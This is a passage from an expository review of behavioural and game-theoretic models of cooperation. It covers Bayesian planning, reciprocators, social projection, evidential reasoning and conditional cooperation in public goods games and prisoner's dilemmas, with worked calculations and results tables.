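By a rough calculation, this second benefit is small in each round for the confident player (α = 60, β = 40, γ = 0.97). With a threshold of four, she is pivotal about 34% of the time, so contributing loses her about 0.32 units now. It also raises the group's expected contribution rate by 1/102, or about one percentage point. If she keeps contributing, this increase makes later successes about 1.7 percentage points more likely, which is worth 0.034 units a round. The effect fades by about 1% a round, so she needs about ten more rounds to recover her loss. In a game of 15 rounds, she would stop contributing after about round 5.

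With a threshold of two, the same player is pivotal only 16% of the time. She loses about 0.69 units by contributing and would need about 35 more rounds to recover that loss, so in a 15-round game she would never contribute.

Khalvati and colleagues found that the model matched people's choices better when it assumed that players planned as though the game lasted 50 rounds. In round 15, the confident player facing a threshold of four is then still planning for 35 more rounds, and she keeps contributing.

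The best plan also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of two, a player should free-ride if the group looks very uncooperative, because her contribution would be wasted, or very cooperative, because the group will succeed without her. She should contribute only if she believes the group is somewhere in between. With a threshold of four, she should free-ride only if the group looks uncooperative.

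### How well the model matched 29 people

The participants, students at the University of Parma, made their choices in a brain scanner. Each played two games without feedback, then 12 games of 15 rounds with feedback, and had three seconds to make each choice. The experimenters told them they were playing with 19 other people in groups that changed from game to game, but a computer program chose all the other players' actions, using a formula fitted to human choices in another experiment. At the end, each participant received the earnings from one randomly chosen game.

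On average, participants contributed 33% of the time when their group needed two contributions and 55% of the time when it needed four. Groups succeeded in 87% of rounds when they needed two contributions and 36% when they needed four. All but six participants contributed more often when four were needed, and five of those six free-rode more than 95% of the time. When four were needed, the contribution rate fell from 60% in the first five rounds to 49% in the last five, so people who knew the game was about to end still contributed about half the time.

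Khalvati and colleagues fitted three parameters for each person, the starting values of α and β and the decay rate γ. They compared their model with two others. One is a reward-learning model that keeps a running value for each action, moves it towards what the action just earned, and selects the action with the higher value. The other is a descriptive rule that predicts a person's choice from their last choice and the number of others who contributed in the last round. To test prediction as well as fit, the researchers set aside one game at a time, fitted each model to the person's other 11 games, and predicted the choices in the game they had set aside.

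| Model | Choices matched when fitted to all games | Choices predicted in games set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating and planning | 84% | 77% |
| Learning from rewards | 79% | 73% |
| Descriptive rule | 78% | 47% |

The descriptive rule's low score is little evidence about whether people plan. Khalvati and colleagues attribute it mainly to the rule ignoring the threshold, which strongly affects what people do. Reward learning is a more serious rival, scoring within four percentage points of the planning model (the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.4 to 8). Always guessing "free-ride" at the lower threshold and "contribute" at the higher one would be right about 61% of the time. The researchers also set the planning horizon at 50 for everybody because it fitted better. The test on left-out games doesn't check that choice, because it re-estimated only each person's three parameters.

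An even simpler alternative did well in an earlier analysis of the same experiment. *A Probabilistic Model of Social Decision Making based on Reward Maximization* (Khalvati, Park and colleagues, 2016) compared a version of the planning model without decay to a rule that looks only at the person's own last choice. In games set aside for testing, the planning model was wrong in 18% of rounds and the rule in 25% when the threshold was four, and in 28% and 29% when it was two. The planning model had the harder task, since it also had to predict the first round and the researchers didn't correct it after a mistake. Still, at the lower threshold, the rule predicted people's choices almost as well as the planning model did.

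The fitted parameters suggest that participants had strong expectations. For most participants, the average of the starting α and β was between 40 and 120, so their prior belief carried as much weight as 80 to 240 observed choices, while a whole game supplies only 75. Almost everyone initially expected two to three of the four others to contribute. The median decay rate was 0.97, so a round still counts for about three-quarters of its original weight ten rounds later. Participants learned little during the game, but that learning mattered to the fit. When Khalvati and colleagues froze each player's belief at its starting value, accuracy fell from 84% to 66%. A small change in belief can matter because the best action switches abruptly from contributing to free-riding at certain values of α and β.

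### Whether the players' assumptions are reasonable

The players in this model would never contribute if they didn't assume that contributions encourage later contributions. The assumption is a fair description of people, since most give more when others do. It was also true of the computer program that simulated the partners in Parma. According to the published formula, a participant's contribution raised each partner's chance of contributing in the next round by up to nine percentage points. Khalvati and colleagues made this point in 2016. Because participants did have influence, the experiment can't show whether people would keep believing in their influence if they had none.

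The assumption fits less well with the players' own reasoning. Each player plans ahead but assumes that the others copy the average, so she expects every contribution to make them more cooperative. Yet under her own plan for a threshold of two, she free-rides once the group is cooperative enough. If the others planned as she does, her contribution might push them towards free-riding.

*A Bayesian Theory of Conformity in Collective Decision Making*, also from 2019, by Khalvati, Mirbagheri and colleagues, tests how many steps of such reasoning people take by comparing a series of model players. The simplest is a conformist, who contributes with the probability she estimates for the group. The next is the planner described above, who assumes the others are conformists. A deeper player assumes the others are such planners, and so on. The planner who assumes conformity matched the choices of nearly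 all of the 29 participants better than the conformist or the next deeper player did.

Predicted contributions fell to zero as the reasoning became deeper, even though the researchers fitted every version to people who often contributed. A deep reasoner expects the others to use backward induction too, so she sees no point in encouraging them to contribute. A shallower reasoner also uses backward induction but doesn't expect the others to. In this model, players calculate without error, and the limit on how much reasoning they attribute to others sustains cooperation.

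People don't seem to plan in this way in every group task. In another task from the same paper, 120 people chose repeatedly between two items, such as an apple and a piece of chocolate, and received one only if the whole group picked the same item. The conformist model described 83 of them better than the planning model did. When everyone needs to agree, matching the group achieves most of what planning could.

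The 50-round horizon is harder to defend as sound reasoning, because participants knew that each game had 15 rounds. In 2016 Khalvati and colleagues called it an error in estimating the dynamics of the game. In *Modeling other minds* they suggest that it saves effort, because when the end is distant the best plan is nearly the same in every round, so players needn't work out a new one each time. They add that groups outside the laboratory usually do have a future together. The participants' choices are consistent with both explanations. Under either, a player who used the correct number of rounds would free-ride at the end and earn a little more.

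People may also care about the group's success directly. Khalvati and colleagues found that raising the value players place on the group reward didn't improve the fit. But Park, Sestito and colleagues (2019), in *Neural computations underlying strategic social decision-making in groups*, explained behaviour in the same kind of game without an exaggerated horizon. In their model, a person weighs her expected earnings from contributing now against the group's expected rewards over the rounds that actually remain. On average, participants gave a weight of 0.65 to the immediate payoff and 0.35 to the group's prospects. This model fit their choices better than models with only immediate payoffs, only the group's prospects, or a dislike of unequal contributions. A separate term for altruism averaged 0.16 with a standard error of 0.16, so there is little evidence of it.

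As in the conformity paper, Park and colleagues' predictions got no better when they let the modeled players reason about what others believed about them. They suggest that people may have had little use for such reasoning because they saw only how many members contributed, not what each one did.

### When players learn how much influence they have

If cooperation depends on players' belief in their own influence, experience could strengthen or destroy that belief. Godara and Herminghaus (2023) simulated this in *Bounded learning and planning in public goods games*, using the standard game without a threshold. Groups of four played 100 rounds with 20 tokens per round and m = 0.4.

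Each simulated player starts with a habit of giving about 10 tokens and has a computing budget that limits how far she can depart from that habit to find something better. With no budget she follows the habit, and with an unlimited budget she finds the best plan given her beliefs. She believes that the others will move a tenth of the way towards her contribution if she gives more than their average, and half of the way if she gives less. If the others average 10 tokens, she expects them to average about 11 next time if she gives 20, and about 5 if she gives nothing.

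Godara and Herminghaus first kept each player's belief about her influence fixed. Players with larger computing budgets then contributed more, because they were better at working out that generosity would benefit them. When players instead re-estimated their influence from the game so far, contributions fell in nearly every case, and fell fastest among the players with the largest budgets. With strong learning, these players contributed least. If a player believes she has no influence, her best plan is to give nothing in every round, and only her habit and limited computing budget keep her from finding it.

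Better planning therefore helps such a group only while its members' beliefs about their influence are mistaken, or at least uncorrected. In half a million simulated groups with randomly mixed members, the members with the largest planning budgets and the longest memories earned the most. So each member gains by thinking more carefully, but a group made up entirely of such members contributes less.

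Players with moderate budgets and moderately long memories were an exception, cooperating more than those with slightly shorter memories. Their estimates of their own influence fluctuated from round to round and were often at values that made contributing worthwhile. Adding a member who contributed erratic amounts had a similar effect and raised the group's average contribution. Godara and Herminghaus left it to experimenters to test whether an erratic member would have the same effect in a group of people.

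Real players don't all revise their behaviour gradually. Hausladen and colleagues looked for patterns in public goods data without assuming in advance what people want. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the rewards that would make a series of choices sensible. Their version lets a person switch between hidden intentions, each with its own rewards. Two intentions, one cooperative and one not, were enough to describe the data well.

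Some participants in ten-round games kept one intention throughout. Others began close to full cooperation and dropped abruptly to free-riding, which could happen in any round. A fifth of all participants, whom Hausladen and colleagues call Switchers, had a close to 50% chance of changing intention each round, and their contributions were only weakly correlated with what the others gave (0.14, compared with 0.41 for everyone else). Their behavior is very different from that of a player whose estimate of the group moves by a percentage point or two per round.

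Switchers made up 41% of participants in seven-round games, 34% in ten-round games, 10% in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues think that people may be trying out both options until they settle on one. However, these figures come from separate experiments, and people choosing at random would also switch about half the time. If the switching does reflect exploration, much of the behaviour in short games comes from people who haven't yet decided how to play, and neither a fixed plan nor a steadily updated belief describes what they do.

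### Valuing those who would do the same

Hausladen and colleagues infer from the outside what players want. A player could make the same inference about her partners and decide on that basis how much their welfare should matter to her. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a simulated player on this principle and called it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action with the highest value of

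own payoff + the sum of (each other player's payoff × the probability that this player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator).

The rule is deliberately circular. A Bayesian Reciprocator cares about others to the extent that it believes they care about others in the same way. If it is certain that a partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator, it values her payoff as much as its own. If it is certain that she is not, it ignores her payoff, even if she is generous to everybody.

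In the four-person public goods game with m = 0.4, contributing is worthwhile for anyone who values the others' points more than half as much as her own. A Bayesian Reciprocator therefore contributes if the three probabilities average more than one half. It doesn't need to influence the others or expect future rounds, so unlike the planners, it may contribute even in the last round. Because its concern for others changes as it learns about them, this account can explain falling contributions, which a fixed degree of altruism can't.

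Players use Bayes' rule to estimate what type of player someone else is. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a donor can pay 1 to give someone else 3, or do nothing. Suppose Bob starts with a probability of 50% that Alice is a Bayesian Reciprocator, 25% that she is selfish, and 25% that she is an altruist who values everyone equally. All players act by mistake about 2.5% of the time. If Alice moves first and keeps her money, Bob's probability that she is a Reciprocator drops to about 2%, because a Reciprocator or an altruist would do that only by mistake. He then won't give her anything, since giving is worth its cost only if that probability is above one third.

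Now suppose that Bob kept his money first. A Reciprocator in Alice's position would conclude that Bob is probably selfish and keep hers too. So when Alice keeps her money, Bob's estimate of the probability that she is a Reciprocator rises to about 66%, whereas in the earlier case the same action lowered it. To interpret her choice, Bob must consider what Alice believes about him, what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this endless chain by having players track what both have seen, and by treating the conclusions anyone would draw from it as shared.

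They then tested whether such players could spread in a population. In each generation, ten players played a series of randomly generated games in pairs, with varying costs, benefits and options. Players who earned more were more likely to be copied into the next generation, and new types occasionally appeared. When the only other types were selfish players and altruists, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type as long as each pair played at least three games. With nine games per pair, they remained the most common until the rate of mistaken actions reached about 30%.

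Even when players never met the same partner twice, Reciprocators could succeed by watching how others treated third parties. This worked only if everybody saw nearly the same thing. When 7.5% or more of observations were wrong, selfish players took over, because Reciprocators formed different opinions of the same player without realising it.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added simple strategies, including tit-for-tat, more forgiving versions of it, and a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. On their own, these strategies sustained cooperation only when fewer than about 10% of actions were mistakes. Bayesian Reciprocators sustained it at error rates two to three times as high. A Reciprocator with long experience of a good partner treats a single defection as a probable accident, whereas a tit-for-tat player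 answers every defection by defecting.

These simulations contain no human data, and their setup favors the Reciprocator. The Reciprocator initially assumes an even chance that any stranger shares its values, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that the exact figure mattered little. Its list of possible types also includes every type it can meet. Under these conditions, cooperation comes from better reasoning about others combined with concern for some of them. The planners, by contrast, are selfish and cooperate because they underestimate how far others reason.

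Careful inference doesn't always protect cooperation so well. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, studied a player who uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely her partner is to cooperate after each kind of move, then adopts the most probable strategy as her own. The players share a resource that becomes less productive when anyone defects. Under the strictest rule, where only mutual cooperation restores the resource, Bayesian tit-for-tat resisted 10 of the 16 simplest strategies, including constant defection. When the researchers excluded strategies that always cooperate or play tit-for-tat while the resource is productive, Bayesian tit-for-tat also raised cooperation in a population that began with only defectors.

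The weakness appears when two such players meet. Each is trying to learn a strategy that the other keeps changing, so their estimates never settle and one occasionally defects. Unconditional cooperators earn more among themselves, so they can replace these learners, but the group is then open to invasion by players who always defect.

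## Treating one's own choice as evidence of what others will do

In a single anonymous round, a player can't influence the others or build a reputation with them, so planning ahead gives her no reason to cooperate. But if she and her partner are alike and face the same decision, her own willingness to cooperate is a reason to think that her partner will cooperate too. Treating one's own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose is what psychologists call social projection and economists often call evidential reasoning. Someone who reasons this way may cooperate even if she cares only about her own earnings, because she expects more cooperation from others if she cooperates herself. Researchers disagree about whether this inference is sound or a mistake.

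### How similar a partner has to be

Ilan Fischer, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, turned the idea into a decision rule for two players, which he calls subjective expected relative similarity. The player doesn't ask how likely her partner is to cooperate. She asks how likely the two of them are to choose alike. If that probability is p, then

cooperating is worth pR + (1 − p)S, and defecting is worth pP + (1 − p)T.

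Cooperating is worth more if p(R − P) > (1 − p)(T − S), which gives

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

For payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 5/7, or about 71%. A player who is 80% sure that the other will make the same choice expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. The threshold is above one half in every prisoner's dilemma, because T − S is always larger than R − P. A player who sees no connection between the two choices therefore defects, as in the standard theory.

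*The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* (Fischer and Savranevski, 2023) describes how people might arrive at p. Partners who have met before can use the share of past rounds in which they made the same move. Strangers must rely on indirect signs, such as each other's attitudes and ways of reasoning. In earlier experiments, signs of a similar personality or a shared nationality increased cooperation.

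A higher payoff for mutual cooperation (R) lowers the threshold, so the rule also predicts more cooperation as R rises. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) compared four prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in R. Each participant played just once, and cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as R increased. Altruism also predicts an increase, so this result doesn't show that people were projecting.

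Using a single probability for both choices can mislead a player. Suppose she believes that 75% of people cooperate, whatever she does. If she cooperates, the chance of a match is 75%, which is above the threshold of 71%. But if she defects, the chance of a match is only 25%, and she earns 4 on average instead of 2.25. Fischer's formula works only if a match is equally likely after either choice. Otherwise, the player has to compare her partner's chance of cooperating if she cooperates with his chance of cooperating if she defects.

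### Why one person's choice counts as evidence

Psychologists long regarded projection as an egocentric bias. In a 1977 study, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that said "REPENT". Those who agreed thought that 63.5% of their peers would also agree, and those who refused thought that 76.7% would also refuse. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013), in *Evidential equilibria*, point out that the two figures add up to more than 100%, so the two groups' beliefs are inconsistent.

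Robyn Dawes argued that such beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose a player considers every cooperation rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If she sees one randomly chosen person cooperate, by Bayes' rule her estimate should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016), in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, report Dawes's proof that nobody should ignore a sample of one, since they would then have to ignore a sample of any size. The player's own choice is a sample of one, so she should expect 2/3 of people to cooperate if she does and 1/3 if she doesn't. By the same calculation, students on each side of the sandwich-board question should expect 2/3 of their peers to agree with them. The two estimates would add up to 133%, so a total above 100% doesn't by itself mean that anyone has made an error.

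A probability of 2/3 is slightly below the threshold of 5/7, so the player defects. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 5/8 and the same player would cooperate.

The psychologist Joachim Krueger developed this inference into a general explanation of cooperation. *Why cooperate?* (Krueger and Acevedo, 2003) proposed that projecting one's own choice onto others can explain cooperation in one-shot dilemmas. Krueger and colleagues later argued that most people, by definition, make the majority's choice, so a player should expect others to choose as she does more often than not. If she considers only the outcomes in which both choose alike, she prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. On their account, she needn't believe she can influence anybody. However, a better-than-even chance of a match isn't enough to make cooperation the better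 choice. If 70% of people choose one way, two randomly chosen people choose alike only 58% of the time.

People also seem to project selectively. In *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, Toma and Woltin (2012) accept that projection is rational when nothing else is known, but describe experiments in which it depended on what people hoped for. Participants attributed their own traits to a partner more when they expected to cooperate than when they expected to compete. This difference appeared only when success was likely, and then only if participants were told that their own characteristics, not the partner's, would be responsible for it. Who is responsible for success has no bearing on how similar two people are, so statistical inference can't be the whole explanation.

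Projection may also lead people to cooperate too much. Krueger and colleagues asked 250 students in Switzerland to imagine a volunteer's dilemma with one other person. Volunteers would receive one electric shock. Those who held back would receive none if the other person volunteered and two if neither did. Volunteering is the better choice for a player who thinks the chance that both will choose the same way is above one half. 68% said they would volunteer with a distant acquaintance and 87% with the person closest to them, compared with 50% in the selfish equilibrium. When both volunteer, one of the shocks is unnecessary. But the students weren't asked what they expected the other person to do, so concern for that person could also explain their answers.

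### From two players to a group

In a public goods game, each unit a player contributes costs her 1 and returns m. Suppose that each unit she gives also raises her estimate of every other member's gift by q. She then expects the other N − 1 members to give q(N − 1) more in total, of which she receives m per unit. Contributing pays if

m + mq(N − 1) > 1, or q > (1 − m) / (m(N − 1)).

With four players and m = 0.4, the threshold is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. A player who contributes all 20 of her points must therefore expect each of the others to give over 10 points more than if she gave nothing.

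How the threshold changes as the group grows depends on whether m or the multiplier on the pool stays fixed. If m stays at 0.4, each new member adds to what the player can expect to receive, and the threshold falls towards zero. Radio is roughly like this, since all listeners can enjoy the same programme without using it up. If the multiplier stays at 1.6 instead, each member's return is 1.6/N, which shrinks as the group grows, and the threshold rises towards 1/1.6 = 0.625.

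| Group size | Needed q if m stays at 0.4 | Needed q if the multiplier stays at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

If m is fixed, a player in a group of 100 needs only a weak belief that others resemble her to cooperate, provided she applies that belief to all 99 of them.

Fischer, Rubenstein and Levin (2022), in *Vaccination-hesitancy and global warming*, avoid this calculation by treating the rest of the public as one opponent. They model action on climate change as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Someone who sees the public as 60% similar to herself expects 2.2 from acting and 2.8 from not acting. At 90% similarity, she expects 2.8 from acting and 2.2 from not acting. Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should emphasise what people have in common. But their model requires her to believe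 that enough of the public will probably act if she does and probably won't if she doesn't. That is a strong assumption about millions of people, many of whom she has no reason to think are like her.

### Weighing one's own act against what others have done

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky coined the term "quasi-magical thinking" for behaving as if one's choice could affect something it can't, without believing that it can. Masel (2007), in *A Bayesian model of quasi-magical thinking can explain observed cooperation*, applied this idea to the public goods game. *Evolving useful delusions* (Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz, 2014) summarises Masel's argument that quasi-magical thinking could come from a reasonable bias in how people draw inferences, because assuming that others are like oneself is a quick way to make an accurate prediction when information is scarce. Masel showed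 that players who use quasi-magical thinking while uncertain contribute more.

A simplified calculation shows how much such an explanation demands of a player's prior and of the weight she gives her own act. Suppose players either contribute everything or nothing. Everything the player knows about the others is worth s observed choices, and she counts her own act as w more. With a beta distribution like the one in the model of Khalvati and colleagues, contributing rather than free-riding then changes her estimate by

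q = w / (s + w).

In the four-person game with m = 0.4, q has to be above 0.5, so w must be larger than s, meaning that her own act has to count for more than everything else she knows about the others. A prior that treats every share of contributors as equally likely is worth two choices, so counting her act once gives q = 1/3, which is too low. Khalvati and colleagues estimated that most of their participants had priors worth at least 80 choices. With a prior that strong, counting her act once changes the estimate by about one percentage point.

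The calculation also predicts that contributions fall over time, because the player's own act matters less as she sees more of what others do. Isaac, Walker and Thomas found that contributions fell steeply when m was 0.3 and hardly at all when it was 0.75. The threshold in groups of four is 0.78 at the lower return and 0.11 at the higher one, so the calculation gets the direction of this difference right. But a player who begins with the prior worth two choices and counts every choice once, including her own, never contributes at the lower return. At the higher return she contributes for two rounds and then stops. If projection alone kept real contributions high at that return, people must have given their own act far more weight than someone else's, or largely forgotten what they had seen.

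Kaznatcheev and colleagues adapted Masel's idea into a rule with such a lasting bias. Each time the player sees a partner's choice, she also imagines what she would have done in the partner's place, and counts both as evidence of how partners behave. Suppose she has cooperated four times and defected four times, and two of her four partners cooperated in each case. An ordinary Bayesian would estimate a 50% chance of cooperation after either move, while the quasi-magical player estimates 70% if she cooperates and 30% if she defects. The gap never closes, however many rounds she plays, because half of her evidence always comes from her own imagined choices.

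In one of their games, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.3 and the cooperator gets −0.3. With her estimates of 70% and 30%, she expects 0.61 from cooperating and 0.39 from defecting, so she cooperates. In a harsher game, where the last two payoffs are 1.9 and −0.9, she expects 0.43 from cooperating and 0.57 from defecting, so she defects.

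The researchers then let 500 simulated players compete on a network in which each had three neighbours. Quasi-magical thinking evolved and supported cooperation when cooperating required a small sacrifice relative to its benefit, but not when the sacrifice was large. Children in this simulation settled next to their parents, so neighbours probably resembled each other more than strangers would, which would make projecting one's own choice onto them less mistaken than in an anonymous experiment.

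### What happens when only some people project

The economists Sanjit Dhami and Ali al-Nowaihi consider evidential reasoning a heuristic that is less than fully rational. In their theory, players use their own choices to predict what others will do, but only others they consider like-minded. In an evidential equilibrium, each player's choice is the best one given the beliefs that follow from it. The equilibrium is consistent if those beliefs are also correct. Two players who are sure that they think alike will both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and each will correctly expect the other to cooperate. If one of them is in fact a conventional reasoner who defects, the other has still made the best choice given her beliefs, but the equilibrium is not consistent because those beliefs are wrong. When no player treats their own choice as evidence of what others will do, a consistent evidential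 equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium.

Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, require more accuracy. Each player in their model believes that with some probability λ, her partner will do whatever she does. Otherwise she expects the partner to choose independently, and she knows how often such a player defects. Calling that frequency d, she cooperates if

λ(R − P) > (1 − λ)[d(P − S) + (1 − d)(T − R)].

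The left side is the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, weighted by her belief that the partner will follow her. The right side is what she gives up by cooperating if the partner chooses independently. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and d = 1/2, she cooperates if λ is above 3/7, or 43%. This agrees with the threshold of 5/7 for matching, because a partner who chooses independently matches her half of the time, so the probability of a match at λ = 3/7 is 3/7 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 5/7.

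The share of players who defect depends on how λ varies between people. If λ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium cut-off is about 0.44. About 44% of players fall below it and defect, and the other 56% cooperate. Cooperators and defectors can thus coexist even though everyone is selfish and faces the same payoffs.

Daley and Sadowski treat λ as a cognitive error and cite evidence that people overestimate their influence. In a 1975 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people bet more on a coin not yet tossed than on one that had already landed out of sight. A bet is no evidence of how the coin lands in either case, so evidential reasoning can't explain the difference. The model is useful because choices in prisoner's dilemmas are enough to estimate how λ varies in a group, and that estimate yields predictions for other games. In a stag hunt, for example, cooperating is best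 if the partner cooperates but risky if he may not. The model predicts that groups that cooperate more in prisoner's dilemmas will also reach the best outcome in more stag hunts.

### Whether the inference justifies cooperating

The main objection to evidential reasoning accepts that a player's choice may be good evidence about her partner and denies that this is a reason to cooperate:

1. The partner chooses separately, so the player's choice does not cause his.
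2. His choice is therefore the same whether she cooperates or defects.
3. Whichever he chooses, defecting pays her more.
4. When one option pays more in every situation she might be in, and she can't affect which situation it is, she should take that option.
5. She should therefore defect.

Evidential decision theorists accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. They argue that a player should judge each option by what she would expect to happen if she learned that she had chosen it. Learning that she had cooperated would be better news about her partner than learning that she had defected. Causal decision theorists reply that the aim of a choice is to bring about good outcomes, not to produce good news.

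Philosophers know this dispute best from Newcomb's problem. A person can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A highly reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted she would take both. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields a thousand dollars more, yet people who take only the closed box usually leave with far more money. Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem to philosophers in 1969, observed that people divide almost evenly between the two choices. Daley and Sadowski (2014) quote that remark in *A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking*, an earlier version of their paper, but decline to take sides.

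Dhami and al-Nowaihi give an older example from Max Weber. Calvinists believed that God had already decided who would be saved, so hard work could not change a person's fate and could only be a sign of being among the chosen. According to Weber, millions worked hard for that reason. Causal decision theorists think players make the same mistake when they cooperate because their own choice is evidence that others will cooperate, even though it does not cause others to do so.

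Defenders of evidential reasoning can answer that a choice is still information, which a reasoner shouldn't throw away. A strong objection is that a player's choice is evidence about others only because it reflects something she shares with them, such as an upbringing or a way of thinking. She may already know these things about herself before she chooses, in which case her choice gives her no new evidence.

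Suppose half of all pairs consist of two trusting players and the other half of two wary ones. Trusting players cooperate 90% of the time and wary players 10%, and partners choose independently of each other. A player who doesn't know which kind she is has an 82% chance of making the same choice as her partner, well above the threshold of 71%.

| What the player knows about herself | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
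|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| She is trusting | 2.70 | 4.60 |
| She is wary | 0.30 | 1.40 |

Once she knows which kind she is, her own choice no longer changes what she expects of her partner, and defecting gives her a better outcome. She can also see in advance that she will prefer to defect whichever kind she turns out to be. Her reason to cooperate therefore depends on her not knowing which kind she is.

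This rejoinder weakens evidential reasoning as advice for people who know themselves well, but such reasoning may still explain what people do. Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite experiments in which projection appeared to be automatic, while suspending it took considerable effort. People who project without noticing are unlikely to examine their inclinations first, and many may discover how they feel about cooperating only when they have to choose. The rejoinder is also weaker if two players reason in the same way from the same starting point. Neither knows what she will conclude until she has finished reasoning, so there may be no earlier fact about herself from which she could learn as much about the other's choice as she can from her conclusion.

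Limited self-knowledge can therefore help a group earn more. If all its members are uncertain about themselves and project strongly enough, they cooperate and each earns R, while better-informed members would defect and earn P. But a member who stops projecting earns T from a partner who continues, so the group can keep this advantage only if few members stop projecting.

### Players who think others can see through them

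*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) describes a different reason for players to connect their choices with those of others. A translucent player intends to cooperate but thinks that if she changed her mind, somebody might notice, perhaps from her expression, and defect in response. She therefore rejects the first step of the argument for defecting, which is that others' choices would stay the same if she changed hers. If she is right about being noticed, ordinary causal reasoning can lead her to cooperate.

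Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises her partner's by b. She believes that her partner would detect a change of mind, and so defect, with probability v, and that a partner who detects nothing cooperates with probability h. She expects hb − c from cooperating and (1 − v)hb from defecting, so she cooperates if vhb > c. If b = 3c and h = 0.8, v must be above about 42%.

In a public goods game where the other players notice independently of one another, the condition is

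vhm(N − 1) > 1 − m.

This is the earlier group threshold with q = vh. Four players with m = 0.4 and h = 0.8 need a detection probability above 62.5%. As with projection, the required probability falls in larger groups if m stays fixed. But larger groups make cooperation harder when firms compete on price and the cheapest one wins the whole market. A single defector then ruins the others' profits, so the more rivals a firm has, the surer it must be that each will cooperate.

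Participants in most laboratory games sit at separate computers and can't see each other, but Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs that serve them well in everyday life, where others often notice when someone changes their mind. They cite studies in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and in which pictures of watching eyes led people to give more in public goods games. These findings make it plausible that people hold such beliefs in the lab, but Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that experimenters still need to measure how visible people think their intentions are.

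Such a belief could be hard to correct. Capraro and Halpern show that players can cooperate in a stable equilibrium even if each of them knows exactly what strategies the others are using. A player only has to be wrong about what would happen if she changed her mind, and as long as she keeps cooperating, she never finds out that the others wouldn't have noticed the change.

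## Rules of thumb: matching others, copying the group and learning from payoffs

Players who plan ahead or project their own choices onto others estimate what the others will do, then choose the action with the highest payoff given that estimate. Players can also skip most of this reasoning by giving roughly what others give, copying a choice that is common in their group, or repeating whatever has recently earned a high payoff. They can follow any of these rules without noticing that free-riding is the dominant strategy. Whether a group keeps cooperating depends heavily on which rule its members use.

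### Asking people how much they would match

Conditional cooperators contribute more when others contribute more, or when they expect others to. In a repeated game, this behavior is hard to distinguish from an attempt to build a reputation. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated the two by using a one-round game. Forty-four students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and m = 0.4.

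Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table with 21 rows, writing what she would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. The experimenters then picked one member of each group at random and used her table to set her contribution, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. For example, if those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and she had written 5 in the row for 6, she gave 5 and the pool held 23 tokens. Any row could affect real earnings, so students had a reason to answer every row seriously. A selfish student would write 21 zeros, whatever she believed about the others.

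Thirteen of the 44 students were free-riders, who gave nothing whatever the others gave. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and just 12% of their entries were higher than what the others gave. Six students roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, later used the same method with 140 students and found 55% conditional cooperators and 23% free-riders. The 17 replications that Thöni and Volk pooled gave broadly similar results.

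Fischbacher and colleagues interpret the tables as evidence of what people want, such as fairness. But someone following the rule "give a little less than the others" would fill in the table the same way, and some researchers doubt that everyone who fills it in understands the game.

### Why incomplete matching makes contributions fall

Suppose everyone starts by giving 10 points, and in each later round gives 90% of the previous round's average. Contributions fall to 9 points in round 2 and 8.1 in round 3. By round 10 they are 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9 points, even though nobody free-rides or changes their rule.

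A single free-rider can have a similar effect on people who match fully. Suppose three members of a group of four each give the average of what the other three gave in the last round, and the fourth always gives nothing. Each matcher counts the free-rider's zero in her average, so the matchers' mean contribution falls by a third each round.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
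| Everyone matches fully | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone gives 90% of the last average | 10 | 9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Each of three full matchers, grouped with a free-rider | 10 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

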